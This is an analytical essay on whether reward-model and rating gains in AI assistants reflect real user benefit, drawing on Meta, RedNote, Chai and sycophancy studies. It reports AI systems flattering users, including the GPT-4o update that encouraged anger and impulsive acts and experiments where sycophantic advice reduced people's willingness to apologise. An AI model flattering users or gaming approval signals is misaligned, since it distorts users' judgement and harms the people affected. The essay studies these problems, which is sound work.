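V12 led Meta to treat reward-model win rates above 65% as a warning, but the evidence for that limit is weak. V11 and V14 were both above it, and they had the two largest gains in breadth. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 stayed within the limit, but their table lists a win rate of 68.1% for V14. Across all eight versions, the correlation between the reward-model win rate and the change in breadth is 0.50. Without V12 it is 0.85. The win rate was a decent guide to breadth except for V12, where it failed completely. That failure would have been hard to predict from the win rate alone, since V12's was only 2.6 points above V14's.

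A second warning sign, a low win rate on conversations from internal testing, fits these data better. V12's win rate there was only 43.7%, compared with 63.7% for V11 and 57.3% for V14. Nie and colleagues now watch for such disagreement as well. Rejecting every version with an internal win rate below 50% would have stopped V12 and V8 (49.7%), the only two versions without a significant gain on either measure. But it is easy to find a rule that sorts eight past cases correctly, so this one needs testing on new versions.

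### What else changed between versions

The A/B tests compare whole updates, some of which included more than reward-model training, so the gains from V9 and V10 are weak evidence of better responses. V9 let users ask for pictures, and Nie and colleagues attribute that version's entire gain, a 1.7% increase in breadth, to this feature. In V10 the characters began to send pictures unprompted, which the researchers call the main reason for that version's improvement.

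V14's gain of 8.8% may come partly from fixing a language problem. V13 often answered in the wrong language. Between V13 and V14, the share of responses that matched the user's language rose from 58% to 92% for Spanish and from 45% to 90% for Hindi written in Latin letters. People have an obvious reason to come back once they can read the replies. The reward model may deserve some of the credit, because it had favoured English responses to Hindi messages, and extra preference data helped to fix the problem. But it would be wrong to expect a similar gain from an update that only makes responses a little more enjoyable.

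Two other tests come closer to isolating the reward model's effect, since each compared versions that started from the same model. In one, training on prompts from recent conversations instead of older ones raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. In the other, switching to a training algorithm that makes fuller use of the reward scores raised breadth by 1.52%. These tests show that using a reward model well can change what users do, but they don't measure how much of the engagement would disappear without it.

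### Whether Meta's data can set a threshold

Setting a threshold for human ratings requires versions with both a human win rate and an A/B result. Only V2, V3 and V4 have both, from small tests before the launch.

| Version | Win rate, annotators | Win rate, reward model | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | 51.3% | 53.6% | +3.2% (0.5 to 5.9) |
| V3 | 50.4% | 56.5% | +2.6% (0.2 to 5.1) |
| V4 | 50.2% | 57.4% | +2.1% (−1.7 to 6.0) |

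The depth gains follow the same order as the human win rates and the opposite order to the reward model's. But the gains differ by only 1.1 points, and each is uncertain by at least 2.4 points in either direction, so the true order could easily be different. For the same reason, the R² of 0.91 for a line through the three human results is not strong support for human ratings.

The line also predicts that depth would rise by 2.1% if annotators had no preference. With only three tests, the 95% prediction interval includes zero at every win rate, so there is no surrogate threshold effect. The changes in breadth, all below 1%, are no more useful. The annotators were not the users whose engagement Meta measured, which breaks the first rule for a credible anchor.

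Meta could fix this with little extra work, because it already has precise A/B results for V8 to V15 and annotators could still compare those versions side by side. Together with V2 to V4, these would give eleven tests, or nine without the two that introduced pictures, which is about enough for a usable prediction interval.

### Tests on other products

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, tested a system much closer to a general assistant. It answers questions in the search tool of RedNote, a Chinese social platform, using posts and web pages as sources. Their reward combines rules with AI judges that human experts helped calibrate. It multiplies a score for basic requirements, such as factual support, by a score for usefulness, so an answer with invented facts scores low even if it is pleasant to read.

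In a blind comparison on 1,000 queries, experts preferred the new system's answers more often than those of the alternatives. In the A/B test, the share of answers that users spent time reading rose by 1.03% relative to the previous version, and the rate at which users searched again fell by 2.81%. Both changes were statistically significant. The drop in repeated searches is easier to interpret than the rise in engagement, because most people who search again did not get what they wanted the first time. Wu and colleagues did not set a threshold for either measure.

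Two other tests from 2026 involve systems that learn from similar signals but are not assistants. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recommend products on the shopping site JD.com. Their reward model predicts whether a user will click on a product. Training with it raised the average predicted click score of the top ten recommendations by 21%, from 0.198 to 0.239. But the A/B test found no significant change in product page views (up 0.09%), click rate (down 0.09%) or time spent (up 0.01%).

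Xu and colleagues had a possible explanation for the missing gain. In lists of 50 candidate products, ranking by the reward model instead of the recommender moved the product the user chose up by only half a place on average. It moved that product up 11 places in the 42% of cases the recommender found hardest, but in the rest it didn't help or made the ranking worse. They therefore changed the training to apply the reward only in hard cases where the reward model could clearly separate the right product from irrelevant ones. The predicted scores rose slightly less, but page views rose by 0.43% and time spent by 0.23%, both significantly. The two A/B tests ran in different weeks, so they are not directly comparable, but the test with the larger gain in reward score had the smaller gain in behaviour.

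The other test has a stated cut-point, which is rare in this literature. In *SERM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) improved the model that ranks search results on a large social platform. Fourteen-day user retention rose by 0.0359% (p = 0.028), and the researchers note that a change of 0.01% counts as significant on their platform because it has so many users.

The gain is more than three times the 0.01% cut-point, but the p-value implies a 95% interval from about 0.004% to 0.068%. Because that interval contains 0.01%, the result is inconclusive by the platform's own standard. The rate at which users reworded their queries fell by 0.084%, and its whole interval, from about 0.03% to 0.14%, is above 0.01%. The size of the user base explains why the platform can detect such a change, but it doesn't explain why the change would matter.

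The largest effect comes from an older test of a social chatbot. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) had the chatbot on the Chai app write four responses to each message and send the one with the highest reward score. A control group got responses from the same chatbot without a reward model. The researchers trained three reward models on earlier users' behavior and followed new users for 30 days.

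| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for another response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 100 of every 1,000 new users would have been active on day 30 anyway, the best reward model would have raised that number to about 130. Few companies would consider that gain trivial. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, so a team that used conversation length as its only anchor would have chosen the wrong model.

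These reward models, however, learned from behaviour, not from human ratings. Irvine and colleagues also trained reward models on the stars that users gave to responses. One that predicted four-star ratings, the maximum, lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which was within the margin of error. Another, which predicted ratings of three stars or more, lengthened them by 9.8%. Irvine and colleagues did not report retention for either model. The chatbot was also small and weak by today's standards, so it had more room for improvement than a current assistant has.

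### Whether small gains add up

The PRISM-X data allow a rough estimate of the monetary value of Meta's updates. In those data, a win rate of 56% corresponded to 25 cents a week, or about 4 cents for each percentage point above 50%. At that rate, the average update before launch would be worth about 5 cents a week and the best about 10 cents. This estimate can't support a firm conclusion because the PRISM-X data came from different people using a different kind of chatbot.

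A single update will probably rarely be enough. If annotators side with the reward model 60% of the time, a human win rate of 56% requires a reward-model win rate of 80%. An update at Meta's 65% limit would reach a human win rate of only 53%, so a company that follows the limit would need several updates to make an improvement worth 25 cents a week to the average user.

Modest gains from several updates can add up to one large enough to matter, but very small gains add up to much less. V7's lead of 45 to 55 Elo points over V2 corresponds to a win rate of 56% to 58%, or very roughly 27 to 32 cents a week. If each of ten updates won 52.5% of comparisons with the version before it, the last version would have a win rate of 73% over the first. If each won 50.2%, that win rate would be only 52%.

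Adding up published gains can also show progress where there was none. Suppose a company tests 20 updates that have no effect, with a standard error of 0.5% in each test, and releases those with positive results. It will release about ten, with an average apparent gain of 0.4% each, and report a total improvement of 4%. Multiplying Meta's eight breadth results gives a total gain of 21%, which falls to 16% without the two versions that introduced pictures and to about 7% without V14 as well. These totals assume that effects measured over seven days last for months. Nie and colleagues say that model updates explain only part of the growth in engagement.

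A direct comparison between the newest version and one from a year earlier avoids most of these problems. Meta's comparisons with GPT-4o served a similar purpose and are the best evidence that its small gains before launch were real.

The other argument for small gains is that they reach many people. RedNote's search tool has more than 150 million page views a day. If one in ten page views led to another search, a 2.81% reduction in repeated searches would prevent about 420,000 of them a day. If each took ten seconds, users would save almost 1,200 hours a day in total. Someone who viewed ten answers a day would avoid about one repeated search every five weeks and would not notice the difference.

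As with the public agency that saves everyone half a minute, people can disagree about whether a tiny benefit to each person becomes meaningful when added up over many people. The total benefit is a good reason for RedNote to release the update, which costs it little once the training is done, but it doesn't justify telling users that the assistant has become noticeably better. Harms also add up over millions of users, so a company that counts tiny benefits should also count tiny increases in errors or flattery.

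Most published reward-model gains can't be compared with the threshold, because papers typically report only accuracy on a benchmark or a win rate, often from an AI judge. Some of these gains may matter a good deal to users, but nobody has collected the data that would show it.

The table applies the same test to the gains that have some link to an anchor. Its fourth column gives the highest cut-point each gain would exceed, using the lower end of the interval where one is available. Nobody set the cut-points in advance, except for the 0.01% in the search-ranking study, so the verdicts are only illustrations.

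| Study | Gain | Anchor | Cut-point needed for the gain to count | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, single updates V2 to V7 | Human win rate of 50.2% to 52.5% | Willingness to pay, at the PRISM-X rate | About 10 cents a week at most | Probably falls short of 25 cents |
| Nie and colleagues, V7 over V2 | Human win rate of about 56% to 58% | Willingness to pay, at the PRISM-X rate | About 27 to 32 cents a week at most | Inconclusive at 25 cents |
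| Nie and colleagues, V12 | Reward-model win rate of 70.7% | Depth of engagement, down 2.9% | None | Falls short |
| Nie and colleagues, V13 | Reward-model win rate of 58.8% | Depth of engagement, up 19.4% | Below 17.2% | Exceeds 10%, if engagement is what matters |
| Nie and colleagues, V14 | Reward-model win rate of 68.1% | Breadth of engagement, up 8.8% | Below 6.5% | Exceeds 5%, partly by fixing the language of replies |
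| PRISM-X, personalised fine-tuning (no reward model) | 5.8 rating points | Weekly bid, up 43 cents | Below 34 cents | Exceeds 25 cents |
| Meta AI, training on hearts | 28% more hearts | Odds of returning, up an estimated 0.02% | Below 0.02% | Falls short of 1%, if the estimate holds |
| Wu and colleagues, AI search | Experts preferred the new answers | Repeated searches, down 2.81% | Below 2.81% | Above zero, with no agreed cut-point |
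| Irvine and colleagues, 2023 chatbot | Responses with higher reward scores | Users active on day 30, up 30.3% | Below about 20% | Exceeds 10%, from a weak starting point |
| Xu and colleagues, shopping (not an assistant) | Predicted click score up 21% | Product page views, up 0.09% | None | Inconclusive |
| Wang and colleagues, search ranking (not an assistant) | More relevant search results | 14-day retention, up 0.036% | Below 0.004% | Inconclusive at the platform's own 0.01% |

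## Where anchors fail for AI assistants

An anchor helps only if it provides evidence that the rating doesn't already contain. Flattery can raise both the anchor and the rating, as it may have done with the bids and ratings in PRISM-X, so responses can seem more useful even if they have become worse.

Checking an anchor's correlation with the ratings doesn't reveal this problem and can favour the worse anchor. In an invented example, each rating is the sum of three independent parts with equal variance: how useful the response is, how much it flatters the user, and noise. People's intention to return has the same three parts, but with its own noise, so its correlation with the rating is 2/3, or 0.67. A task outcome that depends only on usefulness and its own noise, again with equal variance, has a correlation of 1/√6, or 0.41. Under the strict minimum of 0.5 from health research, intention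 to return would qualify as an anchor even though flattery distorts it, and the task outcome would not.

### Advice on personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test what happens when an AI takes the user's side in a personal conflict. Two of the experiments, with 1,604 people, had already appeared in their 2025 preprint of the same title.

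In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had blamed the person asking, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a response that agreed with either GPT-4o or the readers. One experiment also varied how friendly the response sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In the remaining experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

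The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were after sycophantic responses than after critical ones. Trust was rated from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
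| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

The three gains in rated quality are close to medicine's half-point rule. One clearly exceeds it, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.25, and the other two are inconclusive. A team that used the rule could therefore announce a meaningful improvement even though its assistant had made people less willing to apologise.

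A threshold based on the intention to return would be no safer. Across the three experiments, each extra point of rated quality goes with about 1.2 more points of intention to return, based on a fitted line through zero. If the cut-point is half a point of intention to return, the threshold for rated quality is 0.43 points, and all three average gains are above it. But when the anchor is willingness to repair, a higher rating predicts a worse result, with a loss of about 1.4 points for each extra point of rated quality.

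The experiments are limited evidence of harm. In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes are more convincing, although they rely on the judgement of one online community. Participants' willingness to repair the relationship is also only an intention. But in messages that participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical responses, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones.

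There was also no neutral version, because people often took neutral responses as agreement. The sycophantic chatbot was about as agreeable as leading commercial models of the time, so the critical one was the more unusual of the two. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) did include an ordinary assistant, which had an average satisfaction rating of 4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.76 for a version designed to be objective. Ratings for two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from those for the ordinary one. A company that made its assistant more objective might therefore see satisfaction fall by about 0.6 points, and an anchor based on satisfaction would seem to confirm the loss.

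Users may not realise that an assistant is flattering them. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues mentioned objectivity about as often after talking to the sycophantic chatbot as after talking to the critical one. In an example from Stanford (2026), a user asks an AI whether it was wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The AI never wrote that the user was right, but it called the behaviour unconventional and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

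Direct comparisons between assistants have the same weakness. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. A team could ask separately which response was most pleasant and which was most useful. This adds only one question, but it relies on users to recognise useful advice.

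### Approval and regret in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for a similar problem, "disempowerment potential", which is the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, the assistant might confirm a conspiracy theory, call the user's partner toxic, or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

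The researchers also examined a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated, 79.8% of them with a thumbs-up. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, judgements or actions all had above-average approval. Approval was below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. Some of these users had sent a message the AI had drafted and then written "it wasn't me". But approval was still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

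These differences partly reflect how the researchers identified the cases. They could see only what people wrote in the same conversation. Signs that someone had acted against their values often included regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. Signs of a false belief included phrases such as "you've opened my eyes", which satisfied users would write. Someone who regretted a message a week later would not appear in the data. The study therefore shows that people can approve of conversations that put them at risk, but not how many later change their minds.

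Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering responses. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such responses, generated 32 responses to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Picking from more responses barely changed the share of disempowering ones, so the reward model neither showed the strong preference for them that users' ratings suggested nor corrected the problem.

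Training on human feedback does not necessarily make each model more sycophantic than the last. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used an AI judge to rate various models for agreement and flattery and found no substantial trend towards more sycophancy over time. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models. Developers can counteract sycophancy, but they have to measure it separately because approval ratings may not reveal it.

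### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

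Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Its A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Because the thumbs ratings were now part of the training reward, the test partly measured what the model had been trained to increase. Health researchers make the same mistake when they use one item of a questionnaire as the anchor for the whole.

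Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. The company trusted the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a *New York Times* investigation of the same events. It reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success, and that this version did best in A/B tests because users came back more often. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but The Decoder reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had found it too sycophantic.

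Meta's failed twelfth version lowered engagement, so an A/B test could catch it. But the GPT-4o update raised return visits, so a team that used return visits as its anchor would have counted the update as a success.

### Asking again later

The best way to correct this shared bias is to ask people again after they have had time to see the consequences. The questions should be about what happened, since people who enjoyed a conversation may still remember it fondly a month later. After advice about a conflict, a team could ask, "Did you send the message?", "Would you send it again?" and "Are you and the other person on better terms now?"

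The main drawbacks are missing answers and delay. If only 40% of participants reply after a month, the confidence interval will be about 1.6 times as wide as if everyone had replied, and the people who reply may be the ones who were happiest with the advice. The team must also either wait a month to release the update or release it sooner and be ready to withdraw it.

Delayed questions may also fail to detect a difference between assistants. *Tailored to you* (2026), a multi-session study, asked whether people regretted their decisions or the information they had shared. Answers for two personalised chatbots did not differ significantly from those for an ordinary one. For one of the two, the estimated effect was 0.14 with a standard error of 0.09, which gives a 95% interval of about −0.04 to 0.32. A small increase in regret is therefore still possible, and confirming it or ruling it out would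 require a larger study.

People also cannot regret an error they never discover. Someone who still believes a conspiracy theory a month later will probably still think the conversation was helpful.

### Answers that users cannot check

People often ask an assistant about things they don't understand, such as a tax rule or the side effects of a medicine. They can judge whether the answer is clear and polite, but they may not be able to tell whether it is correct.

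Suppose a new model explains medicines more clearly but gives wrong answers in an extra 3% of cases. The clearer explanations raise its ratings by 4 points on a 0–100 slider. Users notice one error in ten and take off 40 points when they do. The extra errors lower the average rating by 0.03 × 0.1 × 40 = 0.12 points, so the measured gain is about 3.9 points. Willingness to pay would probably rise too, because users who don't notice an error have no reason to pay less.

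If anyone can check a task's result, the team should use that result as the anchor. Running tests on code costs almost nothing, though passing them doesn't prove that the code is secure or easy to maintain. For medical or legal questions, the team needs experts to check the responses. If a doctor takes five minutes per response, checking both responses in 4,900 comparisons would take more than 800 hours.

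A cheaper approach is to have experts check a sample of 500 comparisons, which would take about 83 hours, to see whether users rate correct answers higher than incorrect ones. If correct answers average 72 points and incorrect ones 71, a gain in ratings is almost no evidence about accuracy in that field. Experts should see the same responses that users rated. Otherwise the team cannot match the two judgements, and a difference between them might come from the questions.

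Expert anchors break a rule from health research that the same person should provide both the rating and the anchor. The rule makes sense when the anchor concerns the patient's own experience, such as pain. It makes less sense when the anchor is whether an AI assistant gave the correct dose of a drug, because patients can't tell that from how they feel about the answer. Experts should therefore judge whether the answer is correct, and users should judge whether they could understand and use it.

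### Rare harms

Even if every user noticed every error, an average rating could hide the worst ones. In the medicine example, the average would still rise by 4 − 0.03 × 40 = 2.8 points. If the threshold were 2 points, the new model would pass despite giving 30 more people in every 1,000 a wrong answer about a medicine.

More serious harms can be much rarer. A *New York Times* investigation described by The Decoder found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. With more than 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, that is about one user in 16 million. The true number may be far higher, since these are only the cases journalists found, but even a hundred times as many would be too few to show up in an average rating.

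Problems that are more common can also be hard to detect in ratings. Anthropic estimates that about one conversation in 1,300 has severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. If an update doubled that rate and each additional case lowered a rating by 50 points, the average would fall by only 0.04 points. With a standard deviation of 20 points, a team would need about 2.1 million ratings to detect that fall. Ratings may not fall at all, since people tend to approve of such conversations.

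Counting harmful conversations directly is much more efficient. A team needs about 31,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 harmful conversations in 1,300.

Before the test, the team can then set the largest increase in severe cases it will accept, regardless of the gain in ratings. It releases the update only if the gain in ratings exceeds the threshold and the whole confidence interval for the increase in severe cases lies below that limit. OpenAI adopted a similar principle after the GPT-4o update and now treats problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

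Strict limits require a lot of data. If the limit is one additional severe case per 10,000 conversations and the two versions are equally safe, the team needs about 1.2 million conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of showing that the new one stays within the limit. That is too many for people to read, but AI classifiers can screen them. Sharma and colleagues screened 1.5 million conversations, using a small model to remove the clearly harmless ones and a larger model to classify the rest.

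Classifiers make mistakes too. In a check on 5,000 conversations, the small model screened out about 12% of those the larger one would have rated as having moderate or severe potential for harm. The larger model matched a human labeller's severity rating exactly in 74% of cases and within one level in 96%. False alarms are a bigger problem when harms are rare. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations and the true rate is one in 1,300, it will produce about 13 false alarms for every real case, and someone will have to tell them apart.

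A limit on harm will also block some updates that would have helped many people. Choosing the limit is a value judgement, like choosing the cut-point, and for the same reason the team should record it before seeing the results. A limit of zero isn't practical, because any assistant with millions of users will sometimes do harm, including the old version that stays in use if the team rejects the new one.

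### Thresholds that expire

A threshold describes how people related ratings to an anchor at one point in time. As models improve, people may expect more, so a response that earned 70 points last year might earn 64 today. An extra rating point may also matter less to them, which would raise the threshold.

There is little direct evidence on how quickly this happens with AI assistants. In the data from Sharma and colleagues, the share of Claude ratings that were positive rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. The models may have improved, but the people giving the ratings, or the things they asked about, may also have changed. If users became more demanding over that year, the rise understates how much the models improved.

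The rise also shows why a threshold in percentage points can become outdated. Going from 75.7% to 83.7% removed about a third of the negative ratings, and another 8-point rise would remove about half of the remainder. A team that kept an 8-point threshold from 2024 would therefore require a larger proportional cut in negative ratings each time approval rose.

Familiarity can raise ratings as well. In *Tailored to you*, people rated the chatbot as more competent over successive sessions, whether or not it personalised its responses. A company that compared this month's ratings with last month's could mistake such a rise for an improvement in the model. Randomly assigning people to the old and new versions at the same time keeps this effect from distorting the estimated gain, but it doesn't update an old threshold.

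To fix this, the team should re-estimate the threshold on a fixed schedule. Each time, it should also ask new raters to score a saved set of responses from an old model. Because the responses stay the same, a fall in their average score from 70 to 64 must come from the raters. The saved set should avoid questions whose correct answers change, such as those about current prices.

If each round uses 500 people at $5 each, four rounds a year cost $10,000. Gains from different years will also no longer have a common threshold, and the company could choose to update the threshold only when the new one suits it. Fixing the update dates in advance and reporting each gain against both the old and the new threshold would make this harder.

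### Coding, advice and companionship

The same rating can mean different things in different kinds of conversation. Anthropic found potential for disempowerment in about 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in almost none about software. Higher ratings for relationship advice are therefore more likely to come from distorted judgement than higher ratings for coding help.

The right amount of agreement also depends on what people want from the assistant. Shaoshuai Meng, in a letter to *Science* about the conflict experiments quoted by Simanaitis Says (2026), calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on signals from users. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues note that people use AI as an adviser, a neutral outside opinion, an editor and an assistant. They conclude that any single human standard for how often AI should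 agree is imperfect. This is a reason to doubt that a single rating threshold can work for every use.

Suppose 60% of an assistant's conversations are for coding, 30% for advice and 10% for companionship. An update raises ratings by 4 points for coding and 6 for companionship but lowers them by 2 for advice. The average gain is 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × (−2) + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 points. The update passes a single threshold of 2 points even though it makes the advice worse. If each use had its own threshold, the team would see the loss and could keep the old model for advice or fix the new one.

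| Use | A suitable anchor | How a higher rating could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Tests passed and bugs found a month later | The code looks tidy but fails in unusual cases |
| Advice | What the user did and whether they would do it again | The assistant agreed with the user |
| Companionship | Well-being and contact with other people over several months | The user has become dependent on the assistant |

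When people use AI for companionship, enjoyment is part of the benefit, so ratings deserve more weight than they do for medical questions. But enjoyment may not leave people better off in the long run. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, and neither found a clear long-term benefit to well-being.

Each threshold needs its own data, so if testing one takes 3,100 people, testing three takes 9,300. Testing three uses also raises the chance of at least one false verdict from 5% to about 14%, unless the team makes each test stricter. The uses also overlap. Someone who asks for help with code may go on to ask whether to leave their job, and the team has to decide in advance how to classify such conversations.

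### When users and experts disagree

All these repairs give someone other than the user a say in what counts as an improvement. A critic could reasonably object that adults are entitled to decide what kind of help they want. Experts don't know a user's circumstances, and they have tastes of their own. A company could also use the experts' authority to justify an assistant that lectures people.

One example in *Who's in Charge?* supports this objection. A user who has a report due and hasn't eaten by one o'clock asks the assistant to decide what to do next. One response firmly tells the user to eat now and then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first, but ends by asking what sounds more doable. The reward model gave the firm response 0.84 and the other −0.14. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, people would choose the firm response about 73% of the time. The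 researchers' AI grader classified the firm response as supporting disempowerment, but it seems more helpful, since the user had asked for a decision on a minor matter.

Sharma and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, and that users' approval could reflect a lasting wish to defer. They also warn that an assistant would disempower users if it replaced their values with its own, however good its intentions.

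Users also disagree with one another. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected posts about ChatGPT. Some people valued its validation, and one credited it with improving someone's mental health. Others complained that an assistant that agrees with everything gives worthless feedback. A company could let people choose how blunt the assistant is, which would satisfy more of them than any single tone.

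A preference deserves more weight when people know what they are choosing. The stricter medical definition of a difference that matters refers to informed patients. Many participants in the conflict experiments were not informed in this sense, because they believed a flattering adviser was objective. If someone wants an outside opinion and gets agreement instead, a high rating doesn't show that the assistant gave them what they wanted.

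A team could test this by having an expert note what each response leaves out, such as the other person's side of the argument, and then asking users to choose again. If users still prefer the agreeable response, the team has better grounds for counting that preference. If many switch, their first ratings depended on not knowing what was left out. But the notes take time to write, and users may pick up the expert's taste from them along with the facts. The team could have several experts write notes and check whether users' choices depend on whose notes they read.

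Even informed preferences cannot settle matters of fact, such as whether a dose is safe. They also leave out everyone else the advice affects. For example, a user in a conflict may be satisfied with the assistant, but the person who never gets an apology does not rate the response.
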